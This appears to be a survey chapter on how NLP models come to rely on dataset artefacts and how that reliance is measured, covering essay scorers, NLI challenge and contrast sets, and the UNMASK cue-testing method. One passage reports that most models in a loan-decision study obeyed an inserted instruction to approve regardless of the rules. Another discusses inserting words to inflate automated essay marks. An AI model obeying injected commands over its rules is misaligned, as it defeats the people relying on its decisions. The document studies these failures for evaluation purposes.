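The search succeeded less often than Singla and colleagues claim. They write that adding three to five words moved marks in the intended direction more than 95% of the time. In their results for three words, which cover five prompts, marks rose for 41% to 100% of essays and fell for 14% to 81%. Only one of the 30 figures reaches 95%. They also report no comparison with random words. Almost any edit moves a numerical score a little, so if random words raised marks as often as they lowered them, about half the essays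 would gain anyway. The search's 55% for BERT on one prompt is hardly better than that.

The words also came from a search for the largest effect, so they show that such an effect is possible, but not how often a student would use such words by chance. A successful search doesn't show why a word works either. The word may have occurred mostly in high-scoring essays, or it may have a numerical representation that happens to raise the score.

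Singla and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to look for correlations between words and marks in the training data. If the scorers had learned such correlations, the most effective words should have a high PMI with the marks they lead to. The researchers report that the most harmful words have the lowest PMI with the marks they affect most, yet the values they list are all positive, for example 1.78 for "homesickness" with the top mark on one prompt. They also say that some of the words occur unusually often with particular marks. These statements may refer to different marks, such as those before and after the change, but the paper doesn't explain this.

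The cue explanation does not easily account for two other findings. Many of the words are archaic or foreign, such as "yawing" and "bibliotheque", and a word that rarely appears in the training essays can't have a well-established link with a mark. About 80% of the words also worked on scorers for other prompts, which the vocabulary of a single topic cannot explain. A general link between unusual vocabulary and good marks might explain both findings, but the study did not test for one.

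The BERT scorer apparently used BERT's vectors without changing the pre-trained weights. Singla and colleagues report that fine-tuning made no significant difference. The study gives good evidence of oversensitivity on some prompts, but only suggestive evidence that correlations in the essays caused it.

### Essay scorers based on large models

Studies from 2026 found that at least one newer system was less sensitive to padding. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scorer in which GPT-5 models identify features of a short answer and a regression converts them into a mark from 1 to 5. The scorer assesses skills such as collaboration, so spelling and style should not affect the mark. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers and compared the average marks.

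| Change to the answer | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill under test | 3.09 |
| Add a summary of the scenario | 3.12 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Pair the answer with a question about another skill | 1.69 |

Random errors in up to 30% of the characters also barely changed the average mark. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study in which repeating the answer raised a transformer-based scorer's marks by 0.93 points on a six-point scale, so their system clearly improves on that scorer.

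Both authors work for the company that administers the test. Their averages could also hide many individual changes that cancel out, and they did not search for harmful words as Singla and colleagues did. The stock phrase raised marks by only 0.17 points, but they tried no other such phrase.

Other studies used language models to score essays without training them on human marks. They measured agreement with human raters by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that essay length alone reached a kappa of 0.523 on ASAP, compared with 0.388 for the best of four small models and 0.769 between two human raters.

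Length is therefore a strong cue in these essays. The small models did not follow it, and in 11 of 12 set-ups their marks fell relative to the human marks as essays got longer. This fits the idea that a model picks up a dataset's cues only by training on its labels. The evidence is indirect, because Nguyen and colleagues did not fine-tune the same models for comparison. The link between length and marks is also not wholly accidental, since longer essays often contain more developed arguments.

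Models that haven't been trained on human marks can still be sensitive to their scoring instructions. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, gave models either a short list of criteria or the full marking guidelines. With the full guidelines, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement (kappa) rose from 0.53 to 0.60 when the model gave one overall mark, but fell from 0.32 to 0.24 when it marked six aspects of each essay. The lower agreement is a fault, but it isn't oversensitivity in the strict sense, because the guidelines contain additional information that a good scorer should respond to.

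### Sentence patterns tied to subject domains

A cue can also be a grammatical pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* describes an experiment in which each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for example, took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 such examples and measured how often the models gave the expected Y.

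They then changed the wording in several ways, using either the usual pattern for the type of fact or the pattern for another type. These are the results for the instruction-tuned model with 13 billion weights:

| Wording | Usual pattern | Another type's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
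| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

The first row suggests oversensitivity, because the model often stopped giving the expected answer when only the pattern changed. The antonyms suggest overstability, because the model gave the same answer even when they reversed the sentence's meaning. A larger model did not help. With the wording used in training, accuracy fell by 51 points for the smallest model, 41 for the middle one and 54 for the largest.

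The expected answer is open to dispute, though. In every sentence, the researchers described X and Y only as related, to avoid hints about the type of fact. A person has a native language, an occupation and a place of birth, and this wording does not specify which one to give. If the training data contained several facts about the same person, the pattern was the only indication, and using it was sensible. The drop shows that the models used the patterns, but some of the changed answers may not be errors.

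A pattern alone was rarely enough, since the models in this experiment gave the expected answer to patterned sentences of random words at most about a quarter of the time. The paper's most memorable example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", shows the less common outcome.

The researchers also tested models they had not trained for the experiment. OLMo 2 7B, whose training data included the relevant instruction templates, classified 85% of short messages correctly with synonyms of its "in-domain" templates and 48% with synonyms of the others. But the researchers called a template in-domain for a message if the model had answered correctly with it. Under this definition, any model that does better with some wordings than others would tend to show a gap, whatever the cause. The experiment therefore shows sensitivity to templates but is weak evidence of a link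 between grammar and subject.

### Answer bias and unfamiliar input

A model that has learned a cue should shift its predictions towards the label that accompanied the cue in training. Jia and Wu's models shifted to the marked option, as expected from the correlation. Other causes of sensitivity have no such connection with the training labels.

Some models favour one answer. In Jia and Wu's test of letter scores, the original Qwen3 ranked option A first on all 300 questions, wherever the annotation was. The marked wrong option was A on 52 of them. Counting those 52 answers as following the cue would give a rate of 17.3%, even though the model's top choice never depended on the cue.

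Answer bias can also make a real cue more effective. Suppose a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.08. A cue that adds ln 9 to the log-odds raises this to 0.44, which is not enough to change the answer. If the model also has a bias of 1.5 log-odds towards contradiction, it starts from 0.28, and the same cue raises this to 0.78, which changes the answer to contradiction.

Unfamiliar input is another possible cause. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, RoBERTa and two other models on ordinary text, then tested them on text with typing errors, odd capitals, digits in place of letters and other noise. Accuracy fell, even though the noise could not have been a cue for any label if, as the researchers assumed, the training data contained none.

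In a separate experiment, they measured how easily each model learned to detect each kind of noise. They gave the training texts random labels and added noise only to texts with one of the labels, so only the noise predicted the label. The models tended to lose the most accuracy from noise they easily learned to detect. This is a correlation across models and kinds of noise, but it shows that a model can be oversensitive to a feature that never predicted a label in its training data.

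### Prompt format and scoring method

The format of a prompt can also affect results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Sclar and colleagues varied only incidental choices such as separators, letter case and spacing. Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that these changes moved accuracy on a single task by up to 76 percentage points.

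Later work attributes much of this kind of variation to how researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. When they scored Gemma 2 by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy on science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. They report a range of 17 points for these judged answers, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.

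However, accuracy can stay stable while answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked answers to 300 questions across six datasets and found that only 73% of the questions got the same result, right or wrong, in all 12 templates. On a set of very difficult science questions, the share was 52%. A question counts as changed if even one of its 12 results differs, so a single rewording would change far fewer answers. Still, Hua and colleagues overstate their case when they attribute prompt sensitivity largely to the scoring method, because some answers did switch between right and wrong, and those switches cancelled out in the average.

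Unreadable answers are a related problem. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, gave four models the same questions with five different sets of formatting instructions. The index is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy:

FSI = max_f A_f − min_f A_f

where A_f is the accuracy with format f. Averaged over seven tasks, it was 0.024 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 0.763 for Phi-4. When the instructions asked for JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 usually put a code-block marker in front of its answer. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of these answers and counted the rest as wrong.

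Most of Phi-4's apparent sensitivity is therefore weak evidence about whether it could answer the questions correctly. The model did make a different error, because the instructions forbade such markers. It may have learned from its training data to put JSON in a code block, which would itself be an accidental pattern, but Mehta did not investigate this.

No single explanation is likely to cover every model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measured the effect of letter case, separators and similar details on 50 open models and concluded that several factors contribute.

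### How stable strong models are

Strong models now handle many harmless changes well, at least on average. Golsefid made 4,473 variants of 100 school mathematics problems and calculated the share of correct answers, giving larger changes more weight.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
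| Spelling errors and other noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Layout and format | 99% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Additional background | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

The two stronger models lost at most about three points from any change other than conflicting instructions. Of the weaker models, GPT-4o mini lost over 20 points from irrelevant sentences, and Phi-4 mini lost 25 from noise. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and results on school mathematics may not apply to tasks where the right answer is less clear.

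Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found similar stability in decisions that follow explicit rules. In one case, an applicant's credit score was 672 and the minimum for a loan was 680. Eight models received either an emotional story of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length. The difference in approval rates had an effect size of h = 0.003, where

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

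and p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. If about half of the applications succeed, this corresponds to 0.15 percentage points. Chun and Elkins cite effects of 0.3 to 0.8 for people in comparable situations, which would be at least 15 points. The models were not simply rigid, since they usually changed their decision when the relevant facts changed, for instance when the credit score rose to 700. Seven of the eight also obeyed an inserted instruction to approve regardless, so their stability did not extend to direct commands.

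*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that paraphrasing caused no statistically reliable change in four models' decisions across 262 prompts, but notes that other rewordings might still have an effect.

Prompt wording still affects the most recent models in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent a creature from another planet and scored how unusual it was. Across six versions of the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.1 to 5.1. Each new wording had only ten responses per model, and the wordings were not quite equivalent, since one said the creature had "evolved". The task also has no single right answer, so inventing a different creature when the wording changes is not an error.

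## How a model's reliance on artefacts is measured

A trained model does not necessarily use every cue in its dataset. Even where a hypothesis-only baseline succeeds, a model that also sees the premise could learn to use the premise and ignore the cues. Researchers therefore have to test the model itself. Most methods either select examples where a cue points to the wrong answer or edit the input and record the effect on the model's answer.

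### Models that could ignore the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, fine-tuned one copy of RoBERTa on only the hypotheses in SNLI and another on the full premise-hypothesis pairs. The first reached 70% accuracy and the second 91%. They then selected test pairs that were likely to contain cues because either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled them correctly. In 300 of these pairs, they rewrote only the premise so that a different label became correct.

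One of the hypotheses was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, so the pair is a contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on an ox in the Sahara, which makes the pair an entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would give each edited pair the same label as the original and get nearly all the edited pairs wrong.

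| Right label before the edit | Right label after the edit | RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

The average was 73%, so RoBERTa was using the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger got a similar result, 75–76%, on 300 examples from a related task, in which the model labels whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

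The two researchers describe RoBERTa's accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% on pairs whose label changed from neutral to entailment. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI often add a motive or a detail, and these cues may have led RoBERTa to keep predicting neutral. These edits may also have been the hardest to get right, because the premise has to confirm everything the hypothesis adds. When one researcher labelled the other's edited SNLI pairs, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.78, which corresponds to agreeing on about 85% of pairs if the three labels are equally common. Some of RoBERTa's errors could therefore be on pairs whose correct label is debatable.

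The paper's title is therefore stronger than its result. The experiment shows that a model trained on data full of cues can still use the premise, and often does, but it doesn't rule out that the cues have some influence. Srikanth and Rudinger say that the model overcame the cues "in many, but not all, cases".

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* examined the same question in more models, using an edit that needs no human writer. It replaced each premise with one from another randomly chosen pair. An unrelated premise makes almost any hypothesis neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. The researchers checked 50 such pairs per dataset, and on MNLI and RTE the right answer changed every time. On SNLI only 70% of the new pairs were neutral, because many captions mention a man or a woman and annotators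 assume that both sentences describe the same person, so the researchers left SNLI out.

Models fine-tuned on MNLI changed their answers in only 47–82% of cases, depending on the model, while those fine-tuned on RTE changed theirs in 97–100%. The strength of the cues in the data did not predict these results well. Partial-input baselines also did very well on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD2.0, yet models given the full input changed their answers on it at least 97% of the time.

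Part of the MNLI result may come from a shortage of unrelated pairs in the training data rather than from cues. MNLI's writers always had the premise in front of them, so a model fine-tuned on their work was trained on hardly any unrelated pairs and may not have learned how to label them. The test also fails to detect reliance on word overlap. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that relied entirely on overlap would stop answering "entailment" and pass.

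### HANS

A challenge set is a test set built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. One such set, HANS (McCoy et al., 2019), targets three shortcuts involving word overlap. In each example below, the shortcut gives the wrong answer, "entailment".

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
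| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: accept any complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. They used only nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in any order, so a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so they counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

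The half of HANS where the shortcuts work serves as a control. Without it, a model that never answered "entailment" would get a perfect score. In 2019, a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI got 95–99% of the control half right but scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on the other half. It had scored 84% on the MNLI test set, so it did not simply answer "entailment" to everything. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the test in 2026 with new training runs of BERT and RoBERTa.

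| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2019) | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| BERT (2026, average of three runs) | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| RoBERTa (2026, average of three runs) | 81% | 30% | 41% |

The table gives accuracy on the non-entailments only. RoBERTa largely avoids the broadest shortcut but still often relies on the two narrower ones. The scores come from the smaller versions of models from 2018 and 2019, so they don't describe the large generative models of 2026.

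People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Online workers got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. But the workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). If difficult sentences had caused BERT's errors, one would expect those errors to be similarly balanced. They were lopsided, which is good evidence that BERT was following something like the shortcuts.

Scores differ widely between templates, which the averages don't show. BERT recognised 39% of non-entailments like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor", but none of those that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" paired with "The lawyer called the judge". Scores also vary between training runs. In 2026, the three BERT runs differed only in their random seed, yet they averaged 9.5% on lexical overlap with a standard deviation of 9.8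 points, so a researcher who trained only one model could have got a noticeably better or worse result by luck.

### The same cue in ordinary examples

Joshi and colleagues object that HANS tests more than the shortcut. To keep the word overlap but change the label, its makers had to make other changes, such as putting the premise in the passive or adding "probably". A model can then fail because it has rarely seen the new construction. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise.

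| Model and test | Entailments | Non-entailments | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base on HANS | 99.2% | 12.9% | 86.3 |
| BERT-base on high-overlap MNLI pairs | 96.4% | 82.5% | 13.9 |
| RoBERTa-large on HANS | 99.9% | 56.2% | 43.7 |
| RoBERTa-large on high-overlap MNLI pairs | 97.1% | 93.6% | 3.5 |

On both tests, the models do worse when overlap points to the wrong answer, but for BERT the gap is six times as large on HANS. The smaller figure is the better estimate of how often overlap misleads BERT on text like MNLI. HANS indicates what the model falls back on when the grammar is unfamiliar.

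But the smaller figure probably understates the reliance, because ordinary examples can contain a second cue that cancels the first. McCoy and colleagues found 261 pairs in MNLI's training data that contradict the overlap shortcut. (Tu and colleagues later counted 727, presumably because they matched words differently.) In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label such pairs correctly by detecting the negation, without working out how the sentences relate. HANS has no such easy cue, which is one reason to keep using it.

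*Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) automates the search for counterexamples within the original dataset, so nobody has to name the cue in advance. One of its methods trains a model on the hypotheses alone and selects the test pairs for which that model assigns the lowest probability to the correct label. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on all of MNLI with both sentences, scored 90.4% on the whole test set and 79.7% on these pairs. Another method groups similar examples and selects those whose label is in the minority within their group. The same RoBERTa-large model scored 71.9% on these.

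These pairs come from the same writers as the training data, which answers the objection about unfamiliar constructions. But a hypothesis-only model can also get a pair wrong because the pair is hard or has a doubtful label, so misleading cues do not account for all of the 11-point loss. Selecting by minority label has a further problem because the groups come from a smaller RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same data. Examples that this model handles poorly are likely to end up in the wrong group, and a larger model from the same family will tend to handle them poorly too.

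### Contrast sets

Unlike a challenge set, which starts from a suspected shortcut, a contrast set is built from ordinary test examples. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts on a dataset to make small edits to its test examples that would usually change the right answer. For instance, an expert edited a review of a film that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience so that the film creates a deep connection instead, leaving most of the wording unchanged.

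Formally, let d(x, x′) be the distance between two inputs and ε a small limit. A contrast set for the test example x is a sample from

{ (x′, f*(x′)) : d(x, x′) < ε }

where f*(x′) is the right answer to x′. In practice no formula measures the distance, and the experts judge whether an edit is small. Small edits leave most of the original example's cues in place, so a model that relies on those cues tends to give the old answer when a new one is right. Contrast sets therefore mainly detect overstability.

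The consistency score is the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Four of the results were:

| Dataset and task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
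| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1 score for the first two columns) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |

Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four datasets, using examples that another team member had edited. On IMDb, they scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits had not made the reviews harder to judge. On a dataset that tests tracking who is who in a passage, their score fell by 6.8 points, so the edits themselves account for some of the model's loss there.

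The consistency score can reveal more than the two accuracies. In IMDb, each set has one original review and one edited review with the opposite sentiment. Let a be the share of sets in which BERT got both right. If the 93.8% comes from the same 488 reviews, then

- BERT got only the original right in 93.8 − 77.8 = 16.0% of sets,
- it got only the edited review right in 84.2 − 77.8 = 6.4%,
- and it got both wrong in 100 − 77.8 − 16.0 − 6.4, which is zero apart from rounding.

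Only two answers are possible, so a model that gets exactly one of the pair right has given the same answer to both. BERT's answer stayed the same after the edit in about 22% of sets, and it almost never changed in the wrong direction.

Consistency is not comparable between datasets, because larger contrast sets have more opportunities for error. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would have a consistency of 81% for sets of two examples and 59% for sets of five. It is also impossible to tell from a contrast set alone which cue caused a failure, since an expert may change several words at once. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a good score cannot confirm that a model works as intended, because the experts cover only a few of the possible edits.

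### Testing named cues

UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, tries to connect particular cues in the data to a particular model's behaviour. For MNLI it worked as follows:

1. Ravuru and Srivastava showed GPT-4o small batches from a sample of 5,000 training pairs, without the labels, and asked it for surface patterns. Each pattern came with a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One such line checks whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. After they had repaired or rejected faulty code and merged duplicates, 172 of the 625 proposals remained.
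2. They ran the code on all 5,000 pairs and compared the results with the labels. A pattern needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 on one part of the sample and had to pass a significance test that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. It then had to pass again on the 30% of pairs they had held back. They ranked the survivors by strength, frequency and precision, and kept ten.
3. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and looked at training pairs where a cue misleads. If a cue goes with label y, the quantity of interest is P(model answers y | the cue is present and y is wrong). This rate had to be significantly higher than the rate without the cue. All ten cues passed for both models.
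4. GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the cue and keep the label. The code checked that the cue had gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the new pair without seeing the intended label. If an edit failed either check, GPT-4o tried again with feedback.
5. For every accepted edit, they calculated the change in the fine-tuned model's probability for the label that goes with the cue:

Δp = p(y | edited pair) − p(y | original pair)

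They counted a cue as used if the average Δp was below −0.03 and a paired t-test was significant at the 1% level.

The edits are necessary because the result of the third step could have another explanation. Pairs that contain "never" may resemble contradictions in other ways, and a model could respond to those similarities without relying on "never". Comparing two versions of the same pair removes most other differences between the inputs.

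| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average Δp (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
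| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
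| Absolute words in both sentences, negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The changes in the table are apparently BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under three points for the three cues confirmed only for BERT. The tests confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. Three of the cues measure word overlap and five involve similar lists of negative words, so the nine confirmed for BERT are not nine separate shortcuts.

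Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong link in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The conclusion is reasonable, but this cue is poor evidence for it. Its average change of −7.4 points is larger than those of two cues that the test confirmed for BERT, and it failed the test because only 27 edited pairs were available. They estimate that a test of this size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that large. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have confirmed it. RoBERTa's result for "there" with "no" is better evidence, because the link in the data is strong (odds ratio 5.4) but the average change over 78 pairs was close to zero (t = −0.11).

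The same procedure, applied to 13 groups of sentiment words such as "superb" and "terrible" in two datasets of film reviews, confirmed none of them as cues. Nearly all the groups had odds ratios above 3, but in a single training run, removing the words while keeping the sentiment lowered BERT's probability by an average of only 0.3 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the other. This shows that BERT didn't need these words when the rest of the review expressed the same opinion, but not whether "great" would mislead it in a review that expresses no opinion. Testing that would require adding the word to a text where it misleads, as in Schwartz and Stanovsky's sentence about a "great surprise".

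### What machine-written edits leave uncertain

An edit that removes a cue usually changes other things too. GPT-4o removed all the known cues in a pair at once, so the measured change is the effect of the whole edit and an upper limit for any one cue. In the toxicity data, edits that removed words for racial or ethnic groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 48 points, but the same edits could also have removed an insult. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one cue and kept the others, all of the ten toxicity cues except interjections still passed the test for BERT.

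Edits can also make a pair harder. Reducing overlap in an entailment means replacing shared words with others of similar meaning, which the model then has to recognise as equivalent. Joshi and colleagues' objection to HANS applies here too, since some of the 15 points for shared words may reflect the model's vocabulary rather than its reliance on overlap.

A third uncertainty is whether the edits kept the label. A graduate-level reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and judged that 45 had kept it. The other five had mostly drifted towards neutral, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten changed the label, and a model correctly lowered the original label's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 on those edits, they alone would lower the average by 8 points, as much as the effect reported for negation. This is a worst case, because the reviewer considered all five borderline.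 RoBERTa's small changes on three of the cues also suggest that drift was not a large problem for those cues, since both models were tested on the same edits.

A more serious problem is that Ravuru and Srivastava report no comparison with edits of the same size that leave the cue in place. The edited pairs already had the label y, so a well-trained model was probably confident in y from the start and could hardly become more confident. Almost any edit would then lower the average probability of y. The sentiment results partly make up for the missing comparison, because rewriting the reviews hardly changed BERT's probabilities, but an edit tends to matter less in a long review than in a pair of short sentences.

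Their example shows that the code can also miss a cue. In the original hypothesis, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples can be pagodas, "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because its list includes "not" and "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT treats "cannot" as a sign of contradiction, as it well might, edits like this make its reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

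UNMASK's code can capture overlap and relative length, which single-word counts such as PMI cannot. But no line of code will recognise a topic or a style, so UNMASK could miss a model's reliance on either.

### A small audit

Many of these problems become manageable if an auditor uses very small edits and adds a control. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. The auditor wants to know whether a fine-tuned NLI model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, and collects 200 neutral pairs whose hypotheses contain no negation. Each pair gets two edited versions, one with "not" and one with a harmless word instead. For the premise "A dog runs through a field", the model's answers across the 200 pairs might be:

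| Version | Example hypothesis | Neutral (right) | Entailment | Contradiction | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | The dog is brown. | 180 | 12 | 8 | – |
| Control edit | The dog is mostly brown. | 176 | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| Misleading cue | The dog is not brown. | 120 | 18 | 62 | 70 |

The premise does not mention the dog's colour, so "neutral" is right in every row. The table gives four measurements:

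- Accuracy without the cue is 180/200 = 90%. An ordinary test would report something like this figure.
- Accuracy with the misleading cue is 120/200 = 60%.
- The flip rate is 16/200 = 8% for the control edit and 70/200 = 35% for the misleading cue. Adding "not" therefore changes 27 percentage points more answers than adding a harmless word.
- The cue-following rate, the share of pairs on which the model gives the wrong answer that the cue points to, is 62/200 = 31%.

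The model also answered "contradiction" for 4.5% of the control versions, so "not" accounts for about 26 or 27 of the 31 percentage points. With 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the 31% is about six points.

The errors also went in the direction one would expect if the model linked "not" to contradiction. Compared with the control, the model predicted contradiction 53 more times and entailment only three more times. If "not" had merely confused the model, more of the extra errors should have been entailments.

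The test uses neutral pairs to distinguish a model that treats "not" as a cue for "contradiction" from one that overlooks the word. Changing "The dog is awake" to "The dog is not asleep" would keep the correct answer as "entailment", but it would not separate the two models. A model that overlooked "not" would read the sentence as "The dog is asleep" and answer "contradiction", just like a model that follows the cue. With "The dog is not brown", a model that overlooks "not" still answers "neutral", and only the one that follows the cue answers "contradiction".

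The audit would be more useful if it included pairs where "not" does change the answer, such as "The dog is moving" and "The dog is not moving", because a model that ignored "not" everywhere would otherwise score well. To find out whether the fine-tuning data caused the reliance, the auditor also needs a second model fine-tuned on data where "not" is equally common under every label, and preferably several training runs of each model. Jia and Wu used the same logic when they varied how often their planted annotation marked the right answer.

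### Word attributions and confidence

Attribution methods, such as the integrated gradients that Singla and colleagues applied to essay scorers, can suggest where to look for a cue, but a large attribution is not necessarily a sign of a fault. In "The dog is not moving", the word "not" decides the label, so it should receive a large attribution whether the model understands the sentence or only follows the "not" rule. To tell these apart, an auditor still needs an example like "The dog is not brown", and the model's answer to that example is informative even without an attribution.

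Comparing attributions between datasets can help identify artefacts, since a word that is influential in only one dataset is likely to be one. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this works only if at least one of the datasets lacks the artefact. SNLI and MNLI, whose writers followed similar instructions, share many of their artefacts.

Confidence is also indirect evidence. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Srikanth and Rudinger used temperature scaling to calibrate their models, which divides every label's score by the same number before the softmax. This changes a model's confidence but never its answer, and it made little difference to their results. The model given both sentences was usually more confident in the right label than the hypothesis-only model, and its confidence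 in that label mostly fell after they edited the context to reverse the label. In a small group of examples it stayed high, which they attribute to strong cues that do not depend on single words, though they did not test this.

A model can be well calibrated on an ordinary test set and still rely on an artefact. Suppose 90% of the examples containing "not" are labelled "contradiction", and a model predicts that label with a probability of 0.9 for all of them. The model is perfectly calibrated on these examples, although it uses only the cue. On the 10% with other labels, it is still 90% confident and always wrong. Comparing confidence with accuracy on that 10% alone would reveal the problem, but an auditor has to suspect the cue before selecting those examples.

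### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts and partial-input baselines | The data contain cues | Whether a model with the full input uses them |
| Performance retained after deleting words | The remaining words carry information about the label, and the model can use it | Whether the model depends on that information when the text is complete |
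| Replacing the premise at random | The model keeps answers that no longer have any basis | Reliance on overlap, or whether unrelated pairs are simply unfamiliar |
| Challenge set such as HANS | Errors go in the direction that a suspected shortcut predicts | How often the shortcut causes errors on ordinary text |
| Counterexamples from the original dataset | How well the model copes when a cue misleads in familiar kinds of text | Whether a second cue gave the right answer, or whether the examples are hard for other reasons |
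| Contrast set | The model misses small changes that alter the right answer | Which cue is responsible, or that a model with a good score is sound |
| Edits that remove a cue | The edit lowers the probability of the label that goes with the cue | Which part of the edit had the effect; with few pairs, a failed test does not show that the model ignores the cue |
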